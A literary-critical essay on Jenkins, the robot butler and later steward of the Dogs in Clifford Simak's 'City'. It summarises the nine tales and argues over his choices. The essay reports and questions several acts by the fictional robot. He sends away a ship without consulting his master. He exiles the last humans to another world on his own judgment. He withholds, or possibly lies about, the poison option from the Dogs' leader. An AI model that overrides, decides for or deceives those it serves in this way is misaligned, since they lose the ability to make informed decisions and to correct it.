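# Jenkins, the robot steward in Clifford D. Simak's City

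## Who is Jenkins, and what happens in City?

Jenkins is a robot in *City*, a book of linked science fiction stories by the American writer Clifford D. Simak (1904–1988). He starts out as butler to the Webster family, who seldom leave their country house, and outlasts them by thousands of years. In that time most humans abandon the Earth and a race of intelligent dogs inherits it. Jenkins becomes the dogs' steward. He looks after them on behalf of the people who have gone, and can make some decisions for them. He appears in seven of the nine tales, more than any other character.

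Simak earned his living on newspapers from 1929 to 1976, mostly at the Minneapolis *Star* (SF Encyclopedia, *Simak, Clifford D*), and wrote fiction on the side. He grew up on a small farm in Wisconsin. In a 1995 essay, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg quotes him on the family's "long string of noble squirrel and coon dogs". The first talking dog in *City* enters the story chasing a squirrel, but Silverberg thinks it is a mistake to read the book as simple nostalgia for Simak's boyhood (*Introduction to Clifford Simak's City*).

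Simak wrote the first stories in *City* without planning a book. The opening story, "City", appeared in John W. Campbell's magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in May 1944, and readers voted it fourth best in the issue. "Huddling Place" and "Census" each came second later that year. The seventh story, "Aesop", came first in December 1947, ahead of an instalment of a long-awaited E. E. Smith serial. Campbell then turned down the eighth, "The Trouble with Ants". Simak remembered him writing that the magazine had had enough of the series. Silverberg reports that other writers suspected Campbell would not print a story with so little hope for the human race. A lesser magazine, *Fantastic Adventures*, published it in January 1951.

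Gnome Press, a small specialist publisher, released the eight stories as *City* in 1952, with the last retitled "The Simple Way". For the book, Simak wrote a preface and a note before each tale, in which Dog scholars discuss the stories as ancient legends. He wrote a ninth tale, "Epilog", for a 1973 anthology in memory of Campbell. It was added to the book in 1980 according to *City by Clifford D. Simak* (Coats, 2019), though SF Encyclopedia lists the enlarged edition under 1981.

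The book won the International Fantasy Award in 1953. It has never won a Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on, although a 1973 paperback printing credited it with one. Mark R. Kelly points out the publisher's mistake in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*. In 2020, the story "City", in which Jenkins does not appear, won a Retro Hugo, which honours work from years that had no Hugos. Sýkora (2021), in *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, mistakenly treats this as an award to the book, but the vote covered work from 1944, eight years before the book existed. Buhlert (2020), in *Retro Review*, identifies the finalist as the novelette in the May 1944 *Astounding*, and both Telltale Books' *City* and Author Wars' *City* record a win for best novelette.

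### The nine tales

The table follows Coats for most of the intervals between stories. Simak gives few calendar dates, so the later times are approximate.

| Tale | First appeared | Time in the story | Webster concerned | Jenkins's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "City" | May 1944 | 1990s | John J. Webster | Absent |
| "Huddling Place" | July 1944 | 2117 | Jerome, a surgeon | Household robot; sends away the ship that has come to take Jerome to Mars |
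| "Census" | September 1944 | Over 60 years later | Thomas, and his sons Bruce and Allen | Minor: serves drinks, shows a guest upstairs |
| "Desertion" | November 1944 | Over a century later | None | Absent |
| "Paradise" | June 1946 | Five years later | Tyler, a world leader | Minor |
| "Hobbies" | November 1946 | Nearly 2,000 years later | Jon | Keeps Webster House and guides the Dogs |
| "Aesop" | December 1947 | 5,000 years later | The last people outside Geneva | Takes them to another world |
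| "The Simple Way" | January 1951 | 5,000 years later | Jon, briefly awake | Returns to Earth; asks Jon how to deal with the ants |
| "Epilog" | 1973 | Thousands of years later | None | Alone at Webster House; leaves Earth |

Jenkins's age marks the passage of time in the later tales, and the figures given for it mostly agree. Ewald's summary of "Hobbies" puts him at two thousand years old. Kelly, in *Black Gate*, puts him at seven thousand in "Aesop", which fits the five thousand years that Coats places between the two stories. By the same count, he is about twelve thousand in "The Simple Way".

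Ewald also says that only a thousand years pass between "Paradise" and "Hobbies", which does not fit Jenkins's stated age. Jenkins was already serving drinks to Jerome Webster's father, so he must date from before 2117, and "Paradise" takes place in the late 2200s at the earliest. A thousand years later, he would be about thirteen hundred. Coats's interval of almost two millennia fits much better.

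In some of the stories Jenkins has only a small part. In "Census" he brings Thomas Webster whiskey, watered on the doctor's orders, and says he feels in his bones that Thomas will live to hear from the starship his son is flying. Thomas answers, "You haven't any bones." The guest that evening reflects that the robot has served four generations and talks of men long dead as if he had brought them a drink only yesterday. Coats, Kelly and Brown (2019), in *Gone to the Dogs*, all retell "Paradise" without mentioning Jenkins.

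### How people leave the Earth

In "City", people abandon the cities voluntarily, because private aircraft, cheap atomic power, factory-built houses and hydroponics (growing crops in tanks rather than soil) let almost anyone live on a country estate. Their move also makes the world safer, because an atomic war would have no crowded targets.

By "Huddling Place", the estates have become places to hide. Jerome Webster once spent five years on Mars and knows more than anyone about Martian medicine. When his friend Juwain, a Martian philosopher, needs an operation that only Webster can perform, Webster finds he cannot bear to leave home. Juwain dies with his great philosophical idea unfinished. In the 1944 Astounding text of "Census", people still believe it would have put mankind ahead by a hundred thousand years in two generations. Ewald's summary of "Huddling Place" gives the figure as ten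 thousand years.

"Census" also introduces the mutants, solitary people of superior intellect who feel no duty to the rest of humanity. A World Committee now loosely governs the Earth, and over three centuries a hidden population has slipped away into the woods. The committee's census taker, Richard Grant, is looking there for someone free enough of ordinary habits of thought to finish Juwain's work. He finds Joe, a mutant who reads a fragment of it, sees the mistake and will not say what it is. Joe has also started a colony of ants toward civilization, for no particular reason, and he later kicks over their hill, but the ants survive.

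The decisive step comes on Jupiter. No human can live unprotected on the surface, so the staff of a research station use a machine to turn men into Lopers, a native life form. Five men go out as Lopers and none comes back. In "Desertion" the head of the station, Kent Fowler, follows them with his old dog Towser and discovers why. As Lopers the two can talk to each other and think far more quickly, and the planet that looked hellish through the station's instruments is beautiful, so neither can face changing back.

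Fowler does return, five years later, because he thinks people ought to know. By then Joe has completed Juwain's philosophy, which humanity lost through Jerome Webster's failure. It lets a listener sense another person's viewpoint from the inside, and Joe gives it to humanity for his own amusement. Without it, Fowler's news might have done little harm, since words alone could not make anyone on Earth feel what a Loper feels. Tyler Webster sees that people who understand Fowler will want to follow him. He could prevent this only by killing Fowler, and he cannot bring himself to do it in a world that has had no murder for more than a century. Most of the human race goes to Jupiter.

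About five thousand people stay behind in Geneva, the last city. In "Hobbies" they have no work and no government, and they pass the time with painting, elaborate cocktails and similar pursuits. More and more choose the Sleep, a state of suspended animation. Jon Webster, who is writing a history of Geneva that he does not believe matters, visits the old family house and sees what the Dogs have made of the world outside. He concludes that the Dogs will do better without people. He returns to Geneva, seals the city with an old defensive device and takes the Sleep himself, meaning it to last for ever.

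Some people remain outside the seal. Jon's son has already gone to live in the woods, and in "Aesop" descendants of the people outside are still alive. Jenkins takes them to a parallel world, where they eventually die out.

Joe's ants have begun a single enormous building that spreads year by year over the land, and the Dogs and other animals move to parallel worlds to escape it. The wild robots, who have lived and built on their own since their human masters went to Jupiter, also leave and set off for the stars. In Ewald's summary of *Epilog*, Jenkins lives at Webster House with some meadow mice, on a patch of ground the ants have spared. He finds a crack in the great building and goes in. The ants are gone, but they have left mounds, each topped with a model of a kicking foot. Then a ship lands, and Andrew, a wild robot as old as the legends, comes out and tells Jenkins there is work to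 do elsewhere.

### How dogs become Dogs

The Dogs exist because the Webster family felt guilty. In "Census", Bruce Webster tells Grant that because his grandfather Jerome deprived the world of a new way of thinking, the family must try to supply another. He argues that humanity has always had to think alone, and that a second intelligent race would think differently, so each could catch what the other missed.

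He thinks dogs are good material because they have personality and some intelligence, and an ordinary dog already recognizes fifty words or more. They did not advance further because they could not speak and, since they could not walk upright, never developed hands. "But for speech and hands," he says, "we might be dogs and dogs be men." He has given them speech through surgery and grafting on the tongue and throat. To help them read, he is trying corrective lenses, and if those fail he plans to learn how dogs see and print books to suit. Nathaniel, the dog who meets Grant in the woods, speaks in words of one or two syllables with an accent Grant cannot place.

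Bruce does not know whether puppies will inherit any of this, but he thinks he may be able to tell in another twenty years. The later stories assume that they do, and Brown remarks that Simak never explains how. Kelly calls the idea Lamarckian, after the discarded theory that parents pass on changes their bodies acquired in life. Coats describes the method as genetic engineering, which would explain the inheritance, but that is not what Bruce tells Grant he did.

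In "Census," a robot named Oscar, not Jenkins, bathes the dogs and keeps them in order. By "Hobbies," the Dogs have robots to do whatever they can't do without hands, and by "The Simple Way," many other animals, including a raccoon, have robots too.

Bruce also tells Nathaniel to think dog thoughts, not human ones. Nathaniel boasts that dogs can see and hear things at night that would terrify people. Simak develops this hint in "Hobbies", where the Dogs keep watch for cobblies, feared beings from parallel worlds. Dogs have been barking at them all along. The Dogs have also begun to bring the other animals into a brotherhood in which nobody may kill. By "Aesop" the brotherhood covers most of the Earth. Carnivores eat at feeding stations, the animals talk, and there are so many of them that the Dogs are looking to the parallel worlds for room. The Dogs now call all human beings "websters",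 without a capital, whatever their family.

### What the Dog scholars believe

The notes were added for the 1952 book, after the stories had run in magazines. Readers in 1944 took "City" as a story about the near future, but the book presents it as an ancient tale that is probably untrue. According to the preface, Dogs tell these stories by the fire when the wind is from the north, and when the puppies ask what Man is, or a city, or a war, no one can say for certain.

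The notes then give scholars' interpretations of each tale. These scholars have names such as Bounce, Rover and Tige, and Brown compares them to historians of the Bible who try to separate record from parable. Most think Man is a myth, but Tige, whom his colleagues consider eccentric, thinks Man may have been real. "Desertion" puzzles all of them because it is set on another world, and they believe the stars are lights hanging in the sky. They doubt that "The Simple Way" is genuine, partly because it feels different from the other tales. They also assume that Dogs invented robots, because robots suit Dogs' needs so exactly.

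The joke depends on the order of reading. A reader who has just seen Jenkins carry a tray across the Websters' lawn knows that humans had robots before the Dogs did, and one who has met Bruce knows where the Dogs' speech came from. Fletcher Vredenburgh remarks in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs* that by the end of the book only Jenkins knows how Man fell and the Dogs rose. The scholars are arguing over events he saw, and his years of service to a human family are among the things they doubt.

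"Epilog" has no note because, as Sýkora explains, it is not a fragment of the legend. The Dogs have left the Earth by then, and the story is about Jenkins.

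## Whom does Jenkins serve, and is his loyalty good judgment?

Jenkins's first important decision, in "Huddling Place", is a disaster. He sends away the ship that has come to take Jerome Webster to Mars, where Jerome's friend Juwain is dying. How much Jenkins is to blame depends partly on whether Jerome meant to board it, and critics' summaries differ on this. In Black Gate, Kelly writes that Jerome can't bring himself to go. Buhlert and Ewald both say he decides to go before he learns that the ship has left. So does Dewan (2021), in *Towards Posthuman Personhood*, a thesis on the robots of Isaac Asimov and Simak. Buhlert gives the fullest account, retelling the magazine version scene by scene.

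### The ship from Mars

The story opens in 2117 at the funeral of Jerome's father, Nelson, with robots as pallbearers. Afterwards Jerome retreats to his study and leaves Jenkins to say goodbye to the priest, as he leaves everything else to him. Jerome has little need to go out, because from home he can talk to anyone, attend a concert or browse a library. Juwain uses the same technology to pay his respects, and asks why Jerome has never come back to Mars.

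Jerome then goes to the spaceport to see off his son Thomas, who is leaving for Mars. Once the ship has gone, he panics. He barely makes it across the open concrete to the terminal, where he huddles on a chair near the wall. He wants to go home at once, but Jenkins tells him the family helicopter needs repairs. "I understand, sir," Jenkins says. "Your father had it, too." The Websters tend to develop agoraphobia, a fear of open or unfamiliar places, at around fifty. As an experiment, Jerome, who is a doctor, invites about 250 men to visit him. Three come, and he concludes that the fear is spreading among people who live as he does.

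Next Jerome gets a call from Clayborne, an old acquaintance on the Martian Medical Commission. Juwain needs brain surgery and is too ill to travel. Jerome says he cannot come, but Clayborne refuses to accept this and sends a ship straight to the estate. Henderson, the president of the World Committee, also calls and tells Jerome that Juwain's unfinished philosophy will be lost if Juwain dies.

Jerome is terrified, but he decides to try. Packing a bag brings on another panic attack. Jenkins then tells him that a ship has landed and that the men aboard wanted to take him to Mars. When Jerome asks why Jenkins didn't call him, Jenkins replies that the idea was too preposterous to bother him with.

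The accounts differ on how Jenkins got rid of the visitors. According to Dewan, there were two men, and Jenkins convinced them that his master would never go. In Buhlert's retelling, he ordered them to leave and threw them out when they refused. Buhlert's version reflects worse on Jenkins, because men who refused to leave had presumably tried to explain why they had come.

### What Jenkins got wrong

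Jerome had not ordered Jenkins to send the ship away. He seems not to have mentioned it to Jenkins, who was so surprised when it came. But he had long left Jenkins to deal with visitors, so Jenkins sent these away himself.

Jerome had decided to go. Jenkins could not have known this without asking, but Jerome was in the house, and Jenkins could have found out with one question.

Jenkins acted on Jerome's usual preference for staying at home. This was a reasonable guess about his master's habits, since he had watched both Jerome and Jerome's father stop going out. But he also had reason to doubt it. At the spaceport he had spoken of the fear of leaving home as something Jerome's father "had", like an illness, so he knew that staying at home was not simply a matter of taste. On the same trip he had seen that Jerome could still leave the estate for something he cared about.

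It is harder to say whether staying was good for Jerome. A man who could barely cross a stretch of concrete might have broken down on the way to Mars or arrived unfit to operate. But staying cost him his friend, and at the end of the story he feels that his home has become a trap he will never escape. Jenkins does sometimes put a Webster's health before his wishes, as when he waters Thomas's whiskey, but in that case he is following a doctor's orders. He had no such instructions about the ship, and he seems to have thought only of sparing Jerome a disturbance, not of Juwain's life.

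Buhlert had remembered Jenkins as a wholly sympathetic character, but on rereading the story she found him "almost sinister" and wondered whether he was slyly making Jerome more dependent on him. She had also remembered the humans treating their robots as slaves, but now thought the reverse was closer to the truth.

The suspicion that Jenkins is sly seems too strong. He volunteers what he has done about the ship when he could have kept quiet, and he tells Jerome the truth about his father's illness. But Buhlert is right about Jerome's dependence, whatever Jenkins intended. Jerome has handed over so much of his life that his butler can make the most important decision in it without realizing he is making a decision.

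Jerome shares the blame for what follows. He can speak to anyone from his study, and two powerful men have just begged him to come, so he could at least have asked for the ship to turn back. Simak ends the story before showing whether Jerome tries. Jerome's grandson Bruce later blames him alone for the loss of Juwain's philosophy, which humanity goes without for more than a century and a half.

### From one master to the Dogs

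Since Bruce gave dogs speech to make up for that loss, the Dogs owe their existence partly to Jenkins's mistake. Jenkins takes a long time to become their steward. In "Huddling Place" he looks after one man, and by "Census" he serves a whole family. By "Paradise" he stays with the house even when his master is elsewhere. Tyler Webster is in Geneva as chairman of the World Committee, while Jenkins is still at Webster House. Dewan notes that Jenkins's one small task in the story is to put the mutant Joe in touch with Tyler.

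By "Hobbies," Jenkins is running the house and guiding the Dogs toward a civilization of their own. He still misses the family. When Jon Webster finds an old communication device in Geneva and calls the house, Jenkins is delighted to hear from a Webster and invites him to visit. But he now acts without waiting for instructions. He is carrying on a project that Bruce began many centuries earlier, and he has to work out for himself what Bruce would have wanted. The project has already changed, because Bruce planned a partnership between humans and Dogs, and nearly all the humans have left.

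In "Aesop" the Dogs give Jenkins a new body for his birthday, built by the wild robots, that lets him sense the thoughts and feelings of people and animals. He uses its powers to move the last humans outside Geneva to another world, because he thinks they will endanger the peace the Dogs have made. The butler who once would not let strangers disturb his master now moves human beings for the good of the Dogs. Even so, he does not abandon the humans. He goes into exile with them and returns to Earth five thousand years later, in "The Simple Way".

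When Jenkins returns, the Dogs need help with the ants, and he believes only a human would know what to do. He reaches Jon Webster's sleeping mind by telepathy, and Jon tells him to use poison. Jenkins decides against it because the Dogs have built their whole society on not killing. Earlier, with Jerome, he assumed he knew what his master wanted and acted without asking. This time he asks a Webster for advice, then rejects it for the sake of the Dogs.

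Ace's blurb for the enlarged paperback, reproduced on Goodreads, presents all this as one unbroken career, in which Jenkins is a "good and dutiful servant" who passes from "his owners" to "Earth's inheritors". The blurb is fair to his devotion but leaves out a change in his position. Jerome could have overruled him if he had known about the ship in time. It is much harder for the Dogs to correct Jenkins, because they depend on him to tell them things they have no other way of learning.

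### Alone in "Epilog"

Simak had not meant to write a ninth story, but when he did, he made it about Jenkins. According to Dewan, Simak felt that Jenkins embodied the series better than any other character. In the story, Jenkins keeps house for people who will never come back, with only the mice for company.

Jenkins finds a dead robot inside the ants' abandoned Building, along with the mounds and their kicking feet, which recall how Joe kicked the ants' first hill. Trying to work out why the ants died out leads him to look back over his own life and consider what sort of being he is. He and the ants both owed what they became to human beings, and both went on honouring them long after the humans had gone, the ants by making models of Joe's foot and Jenkins by keeping the Websters' house.

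Andrew comes with a few other wild robots to offer Jenkins work. In the passage Kelly quotes, he says there are other worlds, some with life and even intelligence. In Dewan's summary, Jenkins agrees only after Andrew convinces him that there is nothing left for him on Earth. Jenkins decides that his thousands of years of memories are all he needs to take with him, and he goes.

Simak had written about robots like Jenkins before. Sharp (2023) describes *Cosmic Engineers*, Simak's novel first serialized in 1939, in which robots three billion years old still serve the memory of their makers. They have built an enormous empty city for humanity, whom they regard as their makers' heirs, and they take pride in being good stewards. The humans thank them, say they are not ready for the city, and go home. One of the humans offers a robot his hand as an equal.

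The Engineers can wait for the humans, who may return in a few million years, but Jenkins has nobody to wait for. His service to the Websters ended long before Andrew arrived, and he finally accepts this by leaving the house. Andrew offers him work, possibly among intelligent beings, so he may go on helping others as he helped the Dogs. But this time the offer comes from another robot, who has lived for thousands of years without a master, and Jenkins is free to refuse it. He has made many decisions for others, and this is one of the few he makes for himself.

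### "Robots in place of serfs"

SF Encyclopedia calls Jenkins "excellently depicted" but finds his behaviour in the early stories "uncomfortably Stepin-Fetchit-like". Stepin Fetchit was the stage name of Lincoln Perry, a Black American actor who became famous in the late 1920s and 1930s. Hollywood repeatedly cast him as a slow, shuffling, dim-witted servant, and his stage name became shorthand for a demeaning stereotype of Black people.

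The comparison only partly fits Jenkins. Perry's characters were known for laziness, whereas Jenkins is efficient and seems never to stop working. But he shares their servility. He calls Jerome "sir" and puts his master's comfort above everything else. In "Census" even his remark about his bones becomes a joke at his expense.

The setting makes Jenkins's resemblance to a slave harder to dismiss. In "Huddling Place" Simak describes life on the estates as a "manorial existence", with "atomics supplying power and robots in place of serfs". A serf was a peasant whom the law tied to a lord's land, so the comparison implies that the Websters' leisure depends on unfree labour. Dewan traces the word "robot" to the Czech *robota*, meaning compulsory labour, which itself comes from a word for slave. Kelly quotes the line about serfs as an example of how enthusiastically the story depicts country living,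 and sees Simak's robots as "elegant, serene servants". But when an American writer gives a white-collar family a country estate and a staff it owns, the result is close to plantation imagery, whether or not he intends it.

The strongest reply to this objection is that Jenkins becomes more independent. SF Encyclopedia limits its objection to the earlier stories, and Jenkins is clearly not servile in "Aesop", where he decides which world the last free humans will live in. Still, this does not entirely remove the problem. After the Civil War, Southern writers produced many stories in which former slaves stayed loyal to the families that had owned them. Jenkins somewhat resembles those characters when he minds the empty house and is overjoyed to hear from a Webster. "Epilog" goes further toward answering the objection, because there he leaves the estate and joins robots who have made lives of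 their own.

Simak wrote about robots and freedom more directly in his 1954 story "How-2". Dewan describes its court case, in which a lawyer argues that a robot is far more than a machine. The robots gain their freedom, and factory owners could now be charged with unlawfully restraining a person. Albert, the robot at the centre of the case, then reassures Gordon Knight, the man who assembled him from a kit: "You won't have to worry about a thing the rest of your life." Dewan takes this as the start of a partnership between humans and robots. The life Albert describes is also very like what Jenkins wanted for Jerome when he turned away the ship.

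## What does Jenkins let the Dogs know about humanity, and is he right?

Jenkins knows far more about human beings than the Dogs do, and three times he has to decide how much the Dogs should be exposed to humans and their ideas. In "Hobbies" he asks a human to lead the Dogs. Five thousand years later, in "Aesop", he takes the last free humans away from them. In "The Simple Way", after another five thousand years, he learns how people used to get rid of ants and has to decide whether the Dogs should use the method, or even hear of it.

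### "Hobbies": Jon Webster closes Geneva

When Jon Webster visits the old house, the Dogs already know what a Webster is and think well of the family. In Ewald's summary, they are as delighted as Jenkins to serve a Webster again, and a Dog named Ebenezer cures Jon's warts. Since the Websters left long ago, the Dogs must have learned this affection mostly from Jenkins and the other robots.

Jenkins tells Jon what has been happening outside Geneva. The wild robots are building machines for a purpose Jenkins does not know, and the mutants have shut themselves up in their castles. According to EBSCO's summary, the Dogs have begun trying to "civilize" the wolves. Jenkins then admits he thinks the Dogs and robots need human leadership again to build a civilization on the brotherhood of animals.

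Jon refuses because he thinks the Dogs' civilization "must not be tainted by the stale breath of man's thinking", in the words Ewald quotes. The Dogs are moving "in a direction that man passed by without a second glance", according to another line that Kelly quotes in Black Gate, and Jon expects that people would turn them back toward the path humanity took.

Jon does not seem to tell Jenkins to let the Dogs forget. Ewald reports that Jon returns to Geneva and seals it after a disagreement over leadership, but mentions no order about what the Dogs should learn. If Jenkins later takes the closing of Geneva as a reason to keep human history from them, he is going further than Jon did. Jon wanted to keep people from directing the Dogs, which did not require hiding from them that people once lived in cities and fought wars.

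Jon's judgment is also open to question. He has spent years among bored people in Geneva, where human life has become "a senseless paradise", a line Vredenburgh quotes in Black Gate. His former wife, Sara, has just told him she is taking the Sleep. This is good evidence that the people of Geneva would make poor leaders, but it doesn't show that they would be dangerous neighbours.

Jon seals in about five thousand people without asking them. He does not ask the Dogs either, and they lose any chance of the partnership that Bruce had planned. Jenkins loses the family he has just got back. The seal is also a poor way to protect the Dogs. It shuts in the people least likely to trouble them, who rarely leave their hobbies, but leaves out people like Jon's son Tom, who has gone to live off the land.

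### "Aesop": Peter's bow

By the time of "Aesop" the Dogs live by Canons that forbid taking life, and they have almost forgotten that human beings were ever special. They and the robots have also decided that the past does not exist, because each moment is a separate world in a parallel series. This means nobody can travel back to see what humans, whom the Dogs call "websters", used to be. A Dog who wants to know has to ask someone old enough to remember, such as Jenkins.

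The humans outside Geneva live under the same peace, and they have lost their history too. A young man named Peter, with no tradition to follow, reinvents the bow and arrow. He uses it to kill a robin, and then a cobbly.

Unlike Peter, Jenkins knows how much followed the last time humans invented the bow. He could take the bow away and explain to Peter why it matters, warn all the humans by telling them about their past, or ask the Dogs, whose peace is at stake, what to do. Instead he takes all the humans to a cobbly world, although he expects the cobblies to suffer for it.

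The humans suffer most, because they all lose their home after one of them makes a bow. According to Ewald in *The Simple Way*, they died out four thousand years before Jenkins comes back. He was away for about five thousand years, so they lasted roughly a thousand in exile. Jenkins suffers too, because he goes with them and stays away long after the last of them has died, leaving the Dogs without a steward for all that time.

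Sýkora takes a more hopeful view of the exile. In his reading, killing is an inherent human way of solving problems, so humanity can continue only by repeating its history in another world, and it can do this for ever if there are infinitely many worlds. But the people Jenkins moves die out in the first world they are given.

### "The Simple Way": the answer to the ants

When Jenkins returns, the Earth is so crowded that the Dogs hold a lottery to decide who will move to a parallel world. Now the ants are taking the remaining room. They have constructed a building as large as a township. To get labour, they plant tiny devices disguised as fleas on the animals, and these draw the animals' robots irresistibly to the site. The disguise suits the Dogs, who, as Ewald says, have not killed so much as a flea in five thousand years.

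Homer, the leader of the Dogs, goes first to the wild robots. One of them, Andrew, who will come for Jenkins in "Epilog", tells him the story of humans and Dogs, and of Joe and the ants. Jenkins therefore could not keep the main facts of human history secret, even if he wanted to, as long as the wild robots are willing to talk. But only Jenkins learns how people dealt with ants.

Jon Webster, in Geneva, tells Jenkins to use poison. Ewald objects that the Dogs have no chemistry, but this might not have stopped Jenkins. The wild robots once built him a body that could sense thoughts, so they could probably make an insecticide.

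The moral objection is much stronger, because poisoning the ants Jenkins is asking about would exterminate a civilization. They can build machines and control robots. Jon had been asleep for ten thousand years and was probably thinking of ordinary kitchen ants.

It is less clear who rejects the poison. Ewald and Sýkora both credit the Dogs, and Sýkora says they leave the Earth because they will not break their highest moral rule. But in *City Question 7*, an online readers' discussion, the question is whether Jenkins should "tell the dogs how to deal with" the ants at all, and whether a robot should decide the fate of every creature on the planet. Treating the decision as Jenkins's fits the plot better, because he hears Jon's answer and rejects it himself. If he never passes it on, the Dogs cannot refuse to poison the ants, because they do not know it is an option.

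Ewald describes the poison but leaves out Jenkins's reply to Homer, which is an important omission. If Jenkins says nothing about the poison, Homer can keep asking, perhaps among the wild robots. If Jenkins says that the websters never found an answer, he ends the search with a lie. Either way, the Dogs lose the Earth, and their leader has to plan the move without knowing the one alternative Jenkins had found.

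### The case for keeping quiet

Jenkins's reasons across the last two stories can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Human beings go back to killing, even when nobody teaches them to.
2. Their example, or a knowledge of their methods, would bring killing back among the animals.
3. Peace is worth more to the Dogs than the truth about humanity, and more than the Earth.

If all three are true, Jenkins is right to keep both humans and human methods away from the Dogs.

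The main evidence that people return to killing is Peter's bow, which he made despite growing up in a peaceful world with no memory of weapons. Ewald thinks Jon's advice about the ants confirms that people return to killing, and concludes that humans know only one solution, to kill whoever stands in their way.

Yet "Paradise" contains an exception, from a time when Jenkins was working for Tyler Webster. Webster would not kill Kent Fowler even to save the human race, and in the passage that Sýkora quotes, no man had killed another for 125 years. People had stopped killing even though they still had their history and every kind of technical knowledge, including how to kill. Perhaps they would have started again in time. But Jenkins had seen humans who knew their history keep the peace for more than a century, and it was Peter's people, who had no history, who broke it. This gives him some reason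 to think that teaching Peter about the past would have been safer than leaving him ignorant.

Humans are not the only killers in "Aesop". According to EBSCO, both the humans and a being from another dimension bring killing back, so Peter may have had some excuse for shooting a cobbly. Wolves also lived by killing until the Dogs persuaded them to stop. The Dogs fed the wolves and gave them a place in the brotherhood instead of exiling them. Jenkins never explains why a boy like Peter, who has a bow, would be harder to teach than a wolf.

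In Jenkins's defence, he is judging from what he knows humans did in the centuries before Peter, as well as from one arrow. He also needs to be right about only a few people, since one person with a bow could teach the rest. If he waits to see whether Peter is an exception, and Peter is not, the Dogs' peace may be gone for good. This is a reason to act quickly, but a much weaker reason to send away everyone Peter knows, for ever, before trying anything milder.

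The claim that killing would spread to the animals has even less support. Jenkins's worry is understandable, since many of them were hunters by nature. One retrospective of the book, reposted by Follow the Credits, says that the Dogs "have been bred not to kill" and that Jenkins is left to keep them from learning. But these two ideas are hard to reconcile. If breeding has made the Dogs unable to kill, they could safely hear about poison. Jenkins needs to hide it only if their peacefulness is a habit they could lose.

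If it is only a habit, Peter's case suggests that ignorance protects it poorly, since he had never heard of a bow and still made one. A clever Dog or raccoon, with a robot to do the work of hands, could make the same discovery. Animals who had heard what weapons led to might at least recognize the danger. Jenkins could answer that a discovery that might take ten thousand years is better than a lesson today, and that he can always tell the Dogs later but can never make them forget. This is probably his best argument for silence, but it works only while he is there to tell them, and he was away for five thousand years.

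Losing the Earth harms the Dogs less than it would harm most peoples, because they have other worlds to go to and have already begun to move. Ewald admires them for giving up property rights, which humans have always fought for. In a passage that Sýkora quotes, Silverberg describes the same ending as "passively handing the planet over to the ants". Both writers assume that the Dogs had a choice, but the Dogs knew of no way to keep the planet.

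If Jenkins had told Homer about the poison, Homer would very likely have been horrified and refused to use it, because the Dogs had not killed for five thousand years. Jenkins would then have lost little by telling him, and the Dogs would have left the Earth by their own decision. The secret makes a difference only if Homer would have used the poison, and that is also when it is hardest to justify, because Jenkins was then overruling the Dogs on the most important question they ever faced.

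A defender of Jenkins could reply that Homer is only one Dog, and that once he knew, others soon would too. Even if nearly all of them refused to use poison, a frightened few might ask the wild robots for it. A steward protecting the Dogs from their worst members cannot simply ask their leader. But all governments face this difficulty, and accepting it as a reason for secrecy would justify keeping almost anything from anyone.

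The Dogs have never agreed to be protected in this way. SF Encyclopedia describes Jenkins as monitoring their "forced Evolution". No dog asked Bruce Webster for speech, and at first none could have, because an animal without language cannot consent to receiving it. By "The Simple Way", though, the Dogs have had a civilization for ten thousand years, with a leader and a lottery, and they can travel between worlds. If Jenkins is their moral guide, as Dewan sees him, he might have trusted them with a moral question by now.

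The cobblies have a stronger complaint than the Dogs. Jenkins believes that humans are dangerous, so he sends them to live among the cobblies. If he is right about humans, he has only moved the killing to a place where the Dogs will not see it. Even if the cobblies are dangerous too, and one of them had come to the Dogs' world to kill, Jenkins has no reason to think that they all deserve to share a world with armed humans, just as the humans did not all deserve exile because of Peter.

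### Duty and consequences

Sýkora offers a different way to defend the ending. He writes that in Simak's work deontology always prevails over utilitarianism. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do, while utilitarianism judges an act by how much good it does for everyone affected. Sýkora is writing about Tyler Webster's refusal to kill Fowler, but he also describes the Dogs' departure as obedience to a rule against killing, so his reading might extend to Jenkins.

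A principled objection to killing fits Jenkins's refusal to use the poison very well. On this view he needs only to believe that exterminating the ants is wrong, and doesn't have to show that it would lead to more killing or that the Dogs will be happy elsewhere. He accepts the loss of the Earth, as Tyler accepted the loss of the human race. In "Epilog" the ants have died out by themselves, so the Dogs might have got the planet back by waiting. That doesn't make his refusal a mistake, because on this view it didn't depend on a forecast.

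The exile in "Aesop" is much harder to explain as duty. Jenkins does not kill anyone himself, and philosophers who believe in strict duties often hold that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. He could say that he intends only to protect the Dogs and regrets what may happen to the cobblies. But he puts the humans in the cobblies' world, and only the good this does for others could justify it. That is a judgment about consequences, and a rather partial one, since it counts the Dogs' safety for more than the cobblies'.

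His silence toward Homer raises the same difficulty. Deontologists usually treat honesty as one of the most serious duties, and Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer. If Jenkins deceives Homer for the Dogs' own good, he is treating the rule against killing as absolute and the rule against deceiving as one he may break when the results are good enough. Tyler never had to do this, because he let Fowler speak and then let people decide for themselves whether to go to Jupiter.

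Jenkins is right not to poison the ants. Sending away the humans is his worst decision, because it harms so many innocent people and he tries nothing else first. Keeping the poison secret falls between the two. It may have protected the Dogs from a real temptation, but he could have told Homer the truth and still refused to help with the killing.

### The truth as a legend

In the notes, the Dogs of a later age have nearly reached the innocence that Jenkins wanted for them. In *Ciudad*, the Spanish edition of the book, the editor of the legend explains that killing is a process, usually violent, by which one living thing destroys another. War was apparently killing on a scale that no Dog can imagine. The scholar Rover argues that such ideas could never have come from a culture like theirs, so the tales must be older than most Dogs suppose.

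This innocence has caused the Dogs a good deal of confusion. Their economists and sociologists consider a city impossible, because creatures sensitive enough to build a civilization would all become neurotic if they lived so close together, though in the legend itself living apart makes the Websters ill. The editor, whom the fantasy writer Enge calls "somewhat thick-headed", reasons sensibly from the information the Dogs have been left.

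The editor thinks that, on the evidence, Man was most probably a god whom early Dogs imagined and called on when they were in trouble. Others believe that Man came from another dimension, helped the Dogs for a while and went home. This is almost the reverse of "Aesop", where Jenkins takes humans from their home to another dimension. A third group believes that Man and Dog once developed side by side, each making up for what the other lacked, until they parted. This is very close to Bruce Webster's plan, though the group has no way of knowing it.

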